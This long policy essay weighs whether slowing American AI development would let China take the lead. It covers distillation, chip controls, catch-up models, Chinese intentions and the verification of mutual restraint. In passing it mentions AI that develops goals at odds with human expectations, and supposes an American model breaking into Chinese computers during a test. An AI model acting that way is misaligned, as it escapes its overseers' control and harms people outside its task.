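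In a hypothetical case, AI gains one unit of ability a month until it can automate research and ten units a month afterwards, and China follows the same path six months behind the US. The American lead is six units before automation and grows to 60 by the time China automates its own research. A one-month pause would forgo one unit of progress before automation and ten afterwards.

But the early pause also delays American automation by a month. So when China reaches automation, the lead is down to 50 units, whichever month the US paused. Most of the loss from an early pause comes later, which makes it look smaller at first than it is.

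Delay still does more harm in later months, for two reasons. First, a country that finds its lead too thin a year before automation has time to drop the restraint and recover, but one that finds out in the middle of the takeoff may have only weeks. Second, rules that slow research without stopping it do more damage during the takeoff, because weaker AI researchers produce weaker successors. A 60-day wait to use new models can therefore delay superintelligence by 126 days, though using a two-month-old model would barely matter in ordinary times.

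Slowing down also improves safety more when it happens late in the takeoff. Lifland and colleagues care most about this period because haste is most dangerous then and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment. They criticize a constant compute cap because most of the time it gains comes earlier, when AI systems are less capable.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner made a good case for racing now in order to slow down later. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He wanted the US to have a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" parts of it during the intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes that phrase and objects that he assumed the US would regard a safety regime as an important goal. A government that had insisted for years that every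 month counts might find it very hard to give up months at the end, when each would matter most. Saving the lead for safety therefore makes sense only if someone has committed in advance to using it that way.

### Which kinds of restraint would use up the lead?

The delays below assume that the US acts alone. The last column compares them with a US lead of six to nine months, assuming China continues at its recent pace.

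| Kind of restraint | Likely delay to American progress | Would it remove a meaningful part of the lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | Days | No |
| Approval before release | Very little, if companies can use unreleased models | No, though it could reduce sales |
| More safety research, with compute taken from customers | None | No, though it could reduce sales |
| 14-day waiting period | Two to five weeks | Only a small part |
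| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Two to five months | Yes |
| 15 percent compute cap | About a year | Yes, all of it |
| Temporary halt | As long as the halt lasts | Yes, if it lasts more than a month or two |
| Ban | No fixed end | Yes, all of it |

Most of the laws that state legislatures have passed would therefore do little to reduce the US lead over China. But most rules that would noticeably slow AI down would reduce it, because they give safety work more time by delaying American models.

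The conclusion about the cap is the least certain. If Chinese laboratories could advance only as fast as their own chips allow, the cap would shorten the lead by about a month a year instead of eliminating it. The longer waiting period would also reduce the lead by much less. The loss from a long halt would not shrink much, because even a slow rival eventually passes one that has stopped.

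## Could China keep advancing if American progress slowed?

Chinese laboratories have recently had a fast-moving American frontier to learn from, and they might advance more slowly without one. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, trace the abilities of Chinese models to two sources. Some abilities come from Chinese chips, talent and data. Others derive from the US, through distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, returning researchers and the help that American models give Chinese engineers. The more of China's progress comes from the US, the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

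### Distillation

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways Chinese developers distill American models. The American model can write new training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean errors out of existing data, or grade the Chinese model's answers during training. Its grading matters most for hard tasks, because almost any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after conversion to another programming language.

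Most of the evidence of distillation comes from American companies. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which collects these figures, warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic also says the campaigns used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, though Google did not name the companies responsible. Three companies' reports are stronger evidence than one's, but all three compete with the Chinese laboratories.

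The amounts are large enough to matter, at least for some of the accused. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. By comparison, DeepSeek is thought to have used 6.4 billion tokens to train its R1 model to imitate good answers. The three companies' shares were far from equal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges made up only about 1 percent of the total, or perhaps one to four billion tokens. Distillation from Claude could therefore have helped MiniMax a great deal and DeepSeek much less, unless DeepSeek used accounts that Anthropic never found.

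CNAS also cites the companies' behavior. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, and CNAS thinks firms in such a competitive market would not make this effort unless it helped them. That is probably right, but a technique can be worth using and still explain only a small part of a model's ability. A remark by Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, is stronger evidence because it comes from the Chinese side: "Chinese AI companies must break free from their reliance on shortcuts."

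The sharpest dispute is about Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the accusation implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. The article also describes outside experts who complained that the administration had offered no proof. China rejected the charge too and said its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

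Xian's reply works well against the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5, but less well against the claim that it used some of Fable's output late in training, since two weeks is long enough to collect millions of answers. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused it months earlier of copying. The public evidence does not show how much any of these models contributed to K3.

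### Theft, recruitment and shared ideas

There is much less evidence that China has stolen the weights of frontier models. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes two decades of Chinese hacking of American companies but cites no case of stolen frontier weights. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. One new reason is that Anthropic did not let the public try its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it can do.

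Restraint is difficult because withholding a model prevents outsiders from distilling it but gives them more reason to steal it. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, says American laboratories are not on course to be secure against a foreign state and will probably need the government's help.

Lohn says China has also gained expertise by drawing researchers home with programs such as Thousand Talents and by pressuring others to return. Lohn adds that American policies that deter foreign talent have helped China.

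Many ideas spread without spying. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older essay, points out that researchers read one another's papers, study rival models by talking to them and hire their competitors' staff. It says ideas leak in every direction, which keeps the big companies in both countries within about a year of each other. Hsiao (2026) adds in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. An American slowdown would leave Chinese researchers with fewer new American ideas to borrow, though they could still learn from one another.

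### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia, so Chinese laboratories have looked for American chips wherever they could get them. Washington loosened its export controls late in 2025, but Lohn reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn attributes this to Beijing's wish to support domestic suppliers. Lohn also says Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips. The evidence for smuggling is better than the evidence for theft of model weights, because American prosecutors have brought criminal charges over smuggling.

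Chinese companies have also rented American chips in foreign data centers. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to keep companies from using this remote access to get around limits on shipping chips, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the details. Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of compute. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 1 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Data centers that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

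The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. And it makes it harder for chip designers without US approval to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast is plausible, but it depends on a complete cutoff that has not happened. Halving the number of releases also would not necessarily halve progress, since each model might improve more on the last.

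Enforcement has been weak. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers when the Commerce Department reportedly paused the inquiry after hearing from Nvidia's top lawyer. The department blacklisted Megaspeed only on November 23, after the story came out. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study published in December, tells this story and estimates how the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese firms would change under two policies:

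| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips from big American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls on rental, smuggling and sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two. Strict controls make the biggest difference over the next few years, when many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research. By 2030, more depends on China's own factories and on whether American controls can keep them from improving.

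### Would a slower American frontier slow China too?

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese laboratories would have weaker models to distill and worse models and algorithms to steal. *America First*, a newsletter essay, adds what it calls speculation that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, the US might be able to slow AI progress worldwide by slowing its own, without a treaty.

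American officials and companies also make two claims that are in tension. They accuse Chinese laboratories of depending on American models, and they warn that those laboratories will take the lead if American models stop improving. Both claims can be true, since a laboratory can catch up by copying and then start doing original work. But the more an official attributes Chinese success to copying, the less reason that official has to fear that China would advance quickly alone. Conversely, if Moonshot's defenders are right that its progress is its own, American restraint would slow it less, and the argument against restraint is stronger.

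No available measurement shows how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models. CNAS explains that this is hard to measure because researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. They have neither the data nor the developer's starting model, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Test scores cannot show whether China would keep advancing if American progress slowed. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. That could be because practical skills are easier to distill from American models, or equally because Chinese companies put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for. Even a reliable figure for how much Chinese laboratories rely on distillation would leave some doubt, because a laboratory that took half its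 training data from Claude might have found a more expensive substitute without it.

The crackdown on distillation is the closest thing to an experiment so far. Z.ai, another leading Chinese laboratory, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. An unnamed person quoted by The Business Times said this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. That suggests real dependence on American models, but it is one person's account of one delay, and a model with about three trillion parameters could easily be late for other reasons. Also in November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

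How much an American slowdown would slow China also depends on the kind of restraint. Delaying releases leaves Chinese developers with nothing new to distill, even if American research continues at full speed. A cap on research compute, or a halt, would take longer to slow China, because American companies would still sell their best existing models and might sell more access to them. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from those models until they matched them.

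### What Chinese laboratories do for themselves

Some Chinese advances owe little to copying. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions on Chinese laboratories that fraudulently obtain American models' output, but thinks many people in Washington exaggerate how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Moonshot developed its own methods for making swarms of AI agents work together. Ending the distillation campaigns would therefore "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". Fedasiuk's support for sanctions makes this conclusion somewhat more credible.

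Kimi K3 shows what such a laboratory can do, however much it drew on Claude. In July, Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that it was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open one from any country. China is also getting more use out of its own chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. This frees scarce Nvidia chips for training, but it doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia in research, because running a finished model is easier than training a new one.

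The results for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, are harder to interpret. It scores 47 on a leading index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and ranks twelfth, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"). No Chinese model is in the top ten. 祁 thinks American companies are restricting the spread of their abilities and forcing followers to rely on their own compute, data and training methods. But the index had switched to harder and less public tests in October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. The drop in rank is therefore weak evidence about whether China has slowed down since the crackdown, although 祁 reasonably suspects that the new tests reveal a weakness the old ones missed.

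### Catching up and overtaking

A follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader, and once it draws level it moves only as fast as its own research allows. A simple formula expresses this:

China's pace = p + k × lead

Here p is the pace China could manage with no help from the US, k is how much each month of American lead adds to that pace through copying, and the lead is measured in months of model capability. If the American pace is 1 and the lead has held steady at six months, China's pace is also 1. If China's own research would give it a fifth of the American pace, p is 0.2 and copying supplies the other 0.8.

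If the US then stopped completely, China would take (1/k) × ln(1/p) months to catch up, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives this time for several values of p, and the further time China would need to build a six-month lead.

| China's own pace, as a share of the former American pace | Months to catch up with a US that has stopped | Further months to lead by six |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6 | 6 |
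| 50 percent | 8 | 12 |
| 20 percent | 12 | 30 |
| 10 percent | 15 | 60 |

Copying has little effect on how soon China would catch up, but a very large effect on how soon it would be well ahead. The third row fits Lifland and colleagues' estimate that China would need about a year to catch up, using the middle of their range for the American lead. Parrack's figures suggest a higher value of p, because a laboratory with 3.5 times less compute would still work at a little over half the speed. On those two estimates, China would catch up in eight to 12 months and take another one to two and a half years to build a six-month lead. If China did not hide its progress, the US would have at least those one to two and a half years to notice and restart.

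With p at 0.2, if the American industry slowed to half speed rather than stopping, its lead would shrink from six months to a little over two and then stay there. Subtracting a month of lead for each month of delay would instead put China level after a year. A 15 percent cap on research compute would slow a laboratory to roughly half speed, if its speed rises with the square root of its compute. In this model, the cap would therefore remove most of the lead but would not let China pass, because China could overtake only if the US went slower than China could go unaided.

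These numbers are only as accurate as the guess about p, and k could change too. Better protection against copying would lower k, and halving k would double the steady lead the US holds while it keeps advancing. Chip controls would instead lower p, and only a lower p would make it harder for China to pull ahead after catching up.

### What would let China pass

If the US stopped for good, China could catch up given enough time. It could do so sooner if it pooled its chips in one national project, as the AI Futures Project once forecast it would, if Huawei's production grew, or if the controls on chip rental and smuggling collapsed. Chinese companies would also need better sources of training data to replace what they had been taking from American models.

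The biggest change would come from AI that can do AI research. A follower that copies an ordinary model gets something the leader already has, but one that copies or steals an automated researcher also gets a workforce that can discover things the leader has not, which raises p. CNAS notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training. Chips would limit the effect, because AI researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas. In the AI Futures Project's model, multiplying the supply of top research talent by a thousand speeds up progress only about 25 times.

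A 25-fold increase would still turn the 30 months in the table into about five weeks. China would probably gain less because it has fewer chips, but even a fivefold increase would cut the 30 months to six. The timing of a halt therefore matters as much as its length. China would have to invent an automated researcher if the US stopped before building one. Once the US had built one, it would have to keep the model from being stolen for as long as the halt lasted.

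## Does China want to take the lead, and would it slow down too?

How soon China would overtake a halted American industry depends partly on how hard it tried. Suppose Chinese laboratories working alone would advance at a fifth of the former American pace, catching up in 12 months and taking another 30 to build a six-month lead. If Beijing responded to the halt with enough money and chips to double the pace of their own research, the 30 months would fall to 15, but the 12 months would fall only to about eight, because much of the catching up is copying, which would go no faster. If the laboratories stopped too, they would never catch up.

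### What Beijing says it wants

Since its 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI, the Chinese government has mostly made plans to get people and factories to use AI. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030 (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Under the latest five-year plan, Party organs must take "extraordinary measures" to make China technologically self-reliant (quoted in Lin, 2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*). The plan's target industries include "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that AI controls (Kyle Chan, Brookings, *China is running multiple AI races*).

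Chan thinks China is betting on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI, while America is betting on AGI. ByteDance, for example, has launched a phone whose assistant can operate other apps by itself. Alibaba stores its models' numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory they need without hurting performance. Chan attributes this approach partly to government policy and partly to necessity, since Chinese companies cannot match American spending on chips. Companies that chose efficiency because they lacked chips might pursue bigger models once they had more chips, so their current approach is weak evidence of how they would respond to an American halt.

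Beijing's actions on chips are better evidence. According to Chan, Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to help its own chipmakers, even though Washington now allows them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders" for the chip. A government that expected superintelligence within a couple of years, and expected whoever built it first to win, would probably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing may have feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off, but that is also how a government planning for a long contest would reason. Chinese companies have smuggled and rented the chips they could not buy, so they seem to be in more of a hurry than their government.

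### What the laboratories want

Some of those companies openly want more than adoption. According to Thompson, a transcript leaked from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Founders have reason to sound ambitious in front of investors, and by early June DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion. But DeepSeek also states the goal publicly, as does Moonshot. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who pointed this out to Thompson, thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe, though he admits he is an outlier.

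The evidence since then favors Chorzempa. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they expect AI to become a very valuable product but not to lead to world domination or human extinction. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists, who tend to favor pursuing human-level AI through robotics, expect it to emerge slowly rather than from a sudden leap in software.

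Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They think American companies are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that Chinese laboratories can use the results. A laboratory that believes this has little reason to slow down for safety. It also has a reason to hesitate before passing the Americans, because it would then have no one else's safety work to rely on.

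The Chinese state could quickly redirect the laboratories, whatever they want. DeepSeek at first took no outside capital, but Lin reports that a state-backed fund was leading its latest funding round and that DeepSeek had optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips. Meta bought the AI company Manus in December 2025, and four months later Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the deal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that AI is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. Sheehan also said that they judge each new development without the American assumption that it leads to AGI.

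An American halt might change the minds of leaders who think this way. If the US stopped because its laboratories were close to superintelligence, Beijing would learn that the technology was within reach and that the people closest to building it were frightened.

### What Chinese officials fear

SCSP, an American think tank concerned with competition against China, argues that Americans debate safety and speed, while Chinese officials worry more that AI will weaken the Communist Party's control of information. The officials weigh that worry against their wish for rapid adoption. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay that identified six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, warning that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter rules on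 data and more domestic technology, but did not suggest slowing down.

Chinese institutions study loss of control. The internet regulator recognizes it as a risk in its latest governance framework, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. But SCSP judges that the people who work on such risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Public military doctrine also shows little sign of support for restraint. The armed forces made "intelligentization", their word for building AI into warfare, a formal objective in 2019.

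The strongest evidence that China might consider restraint is a mid-November article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. It warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Still, a government is most likely to consider restraint if it believes AI could kill everyone.

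### Exploit, ignore or reciprocate

China could exploit American restraint by speeding up, ignore it and carry on as before, or reciprocate by slowing down too. An invented example shows how the choice depends on what its leaders believe. Suppose the US has already slowed down, and each response has these effects:

| China's response | Chance that China takes the lead | Chance of an AI disaster | Cost to China of changing course |
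|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 60 percent | 30 percent | 5 points |
| Ignore | 30 percent | 20 percent | None |
| Reciprocate | None | 5 percent | 5 points |

A disaster counts as a loss of 100 points. China's expected score is the chance of taking the lead times the value of the lead, minus the chance of disaster times 100, minus the points lost by changing course. The next table shows that score for three outlooks.

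| China's response | A race to be won (lead worth 100) | A danger to be shared (lead worth 10) | A useful tool (lead worth 10, no belief in disaster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 25 | −29 | 1 |
| Ignore | 10 | −17 | 3 |
| Reciprocate | −10 | −10 | −5 |

Leaders who see AI as a race would speed up, those who see it as a shared danger would slow down, and those who see it as a useful tool would carry on as before. The first two groups fear disaster equally and differ only in how much they value the lead. Evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously is therefore not enough to show that they would slow down if the US did. At these odds, leaders who believed in the danger would slow down if they valued the lead at less than about 33 points, carry on as before between 33 and 50, and speed up above 50.

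The AI+ targets and the restrictions on chip imports fit the "useful tool" outlook best, so at present China seems most likely to ignore American restraint. That would be enough to support the China argument against a long American halt, but it may not be enough against a partial slowdown, because Chinese laboratories that merely carried on might never overtake American ones. Opponents of a partial slowdown therefore have more need to show that China would speed up, and there is less evidence for that.

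### Why a slowdown can look like containment

Chinese officials and state media criticized the American proposals of September 2026. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. State media called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to SCSP. The experts Qi interviewed for Global Times thought the companies asking to slow down and the officials refusing both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. One of them, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

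Global Times is a state newspaper and can choose which experts to quote. But Amodei's essay gave those experts something to object to, because it paired the slowdown with tighter chip controls and promised to preserve the American lead. Both were meant to reassure Americans who feared that China would ignore the slowdown, but they also gave Chinese readers a reason not to join it. An American politician can hardly avoid this problem, because critics would say that a proposal that did nothing to hold China back handed it the lead.

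The same newspaper also published Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), which argues that declaring a winner would clearly not remove the risks both countries face. Xi made a similar case to Trump at the White House on September 24. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he said that the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should keep the technology under human control and use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other".

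That last phrase could easily be a complaint about export controls. Xi asked for cooperation and human control, and neither requires a Chinese laboratory to delay training its next model. SCSP also questions whose control Xi means, because a government that mainly fears losing control of information might be satisfied with AI that obeys the Party.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both points. The White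 House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Xinhua's announcement still called it artificial intelligence.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. If an American model broke into Chinese computers during a test, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation, but the channel would not make the accident less likely.

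Neither side agreed to slow anything down at the September talks. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Beijing therefore had no American offer of restraint to accept or refuse. Bessent may be right that "the Chinese won't pause", but the talks did not test that claim.

The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 produced warmer words but even less detail. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". A day earlier, at the talks, he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but he also said the agreement covered only "major" military actions,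 which would exclude much of what armies do. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for more communication to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. They are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

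These agreements are evidence that both governments see some shared danger. They are weak evidence that either would slow down to reduce it, because keeping a human in charge of a missile launch and opening a telephone line do not slow either country's AI research. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer even if they cannot slow it, and that the US has an interest in doing so whether or not it trusts China.

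### How would either side know?

Slowing down together requires trust or something to replace it. In the invented example, Chinese leaders who see the danger as shared score −10 by reciprocating and −17 by carrying on if the US has really slowed down. Now suppose the US is racing in secret, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent if China slows and 33 percent if it carries on. Slowing would also lose China 5 points, plus another 20 for falling further behind. China then scores −55 by slowing and −33 by carrying on, with no prospect of the lead either way. Reciprocating therefore gains 7 points if the Americans are honest and loses 22 if they are not, so it is worthwhile only for leaders who are at least 76 percent sure that the US has slowed down. Even a government frightened of AI might refuse to slow down because it could not check on its rival.

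Large data centers are fairly easy to find, and satellite images give a rough idea of their computing power, as they did for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. But images cannot show what the chips are doing, and a company can use the same chips to answer customers' queries or to train a more powerful model. A limit on the number of chips would therefore be much easier to check from outside than a cap on research. A delay in releasing models would be the easiest to check, but it would be almost worthless because research could continue during the delay.

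Inspectors would need records of what each company ran to check a research cap. Within the US, Amodei's embedded evaluators and the public accounts of computing that Larsen and Dean propose could supply them. Sharing such records between rival countries would be riskier, because a Chinese inspector who could tell whether an American company was improving its models might also learn how. The US government already accuses Chinese laboratories of taking American methods. The two governments would need a way to confirm computing totals without revealing the research, and they have not announced any work on one.

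China could probably check on the US more easily than the US could check on China. An American limit would be a published law, while a Chinese one might be an internal order. American employees who saw their company break the law could go to the press or to Congress. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Nobody outside China has a reliable count of the smuggled chips there, either. The US would therefore want stronger checks than China needed, and Beijing might well call that unfair.

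### Does an American race create the rival it fears?

Some critics think American fear of China is self-fulfilling. They argue that if Washington announces a race and cuts off chips, Beijing has to treat AI as a matter of survival and then behaves as the Americans predicted. Qi quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, who says Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others." The congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI fits this description, since it cited no evidence that China had such a project.

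The case is partly right about chips. Chan names American export controls as one reason Chinese companies learned to do more with less computing power, and Lin thinks the chip shortage also pushed them towards open models and smuggling. American policy has therefore helped shape China's AI industry. But it did not create China's ambition to lead, since China's 2017 plan came before the broad chip controls and most of the American talk of a race.

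Lin's evidence also supports the reply that China would race anyway, because its companies are racing one another. This domestic competition would continue even if American politicians stopped talking about China. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. More than thirty provincial governments are backing rival AI companies, and in its plan Anhui province gives competition with other regions, not national security, as the reason for its investment.

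However, companies can fight a price war without racing to build superintelligence. Lin argues that this kind of competition rewards efficiency and wide use but leads companies to neglect fundamental research, so it might keep Chinese companies developing AI without putting them ahead of the leading American ones. It is therefore better evidence that China would continue if the US slowed down than that it would take the lead.

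The same competition would make it harder for Xi to reciprocate. Beijing launched a campaign against destructive price competition in 2025, but DeepSeek announced another 75 percent price cut the following year. Regulators also softened their 2023 proposals on generative AI under pressure from the industry. However, only a few Chinese companies are near the frontier, and Beijing has shown that it can stop a single company. In 2020, soon after Jack Ma publicly criticized financial regulators, it stopped the $37 billion stock market listing of his company, Ant Group.

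If American policy can intensify China's rivalry with the United States, it might also be able to reduce it. Washington could most obviously offer chips in exchange for a Chinese slowdown, but Beijing has shown little interest in the H200s it can already buy. It would probably ask for better chips or for the machines to make its own. Washington would then have to give up part of its lead in compute for a promise it could not easily check.

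## Would a lead in AI give one country decisive power?

Whether Washington could reasonably trade away part of its lead depends on how valuable the lead is. Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away implies that it is worth almost everything. A lead that brought only extra sales would hardly justify a serious risk of losing control of AI.

### Three grades of advantage

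A lead could bring a commercial edge, a military edge or a decisive strategic advantage. A commercial edge means that a country's companies earn more and much of the world builds on their models. A country with a military edge is more likely to win a war or get its way in negotiations, but a major rival could still hurt it badly. Mateusz imagines a US that could defeat the whole BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, though with sizable losses. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could dominate the world, and nobody could resist it.

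Mateusz thinks people who want the US to race usually have something close to this last grade in mind. They want the US to be able to impose its values on other countries without doing more harm than is morally acceptable, and to make those values last, which no country has ever had the power to do.

How large an advantage China would have to gain for the argument to succeed depends on the restraint in question. Losing control of AI could kill everyone, so opposing a measure that would greatly reduce that danger is justified only if adopting it would risk a comparable harm. Only a decisive Chinese advantage comes close. A smaller advantage could justify opposing a rule that does little for safety, but such rules usually don't shrink the US lead much either.

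A military edge might be enough for China to take Taiwan. In *AI Race*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch worry that even a brief period of parity could tempt Xi to attack before the US pulled ahead again. They borrow the term "temporal claustrophobia" from Nick Mulder of Cornell University for the feeling among leaders of declining nations that they must act now or never. Mulder's examples include Japan, whose leaders attacked the US in 1941 because they expected to become ever more dependent on it. A war over Taiwan would be terrible, and China could start one without being able to dominate the world. But a steadily growing American lead could give China's leaders the same feeling, so this danger is a weak reason for the US to go faster.

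### The case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner makes a full case in *Situational Awareness* that a lead in AI would give one country decisive power. His argument starts with recursive self-improvement, which might take AI from roughly human ability to well beyond it in a few months.

The leader would next use this AI to develop weapons that its rival could not counter. Aschenbrenner expects automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, stealth and guided weapons. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war just as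 one-sided.

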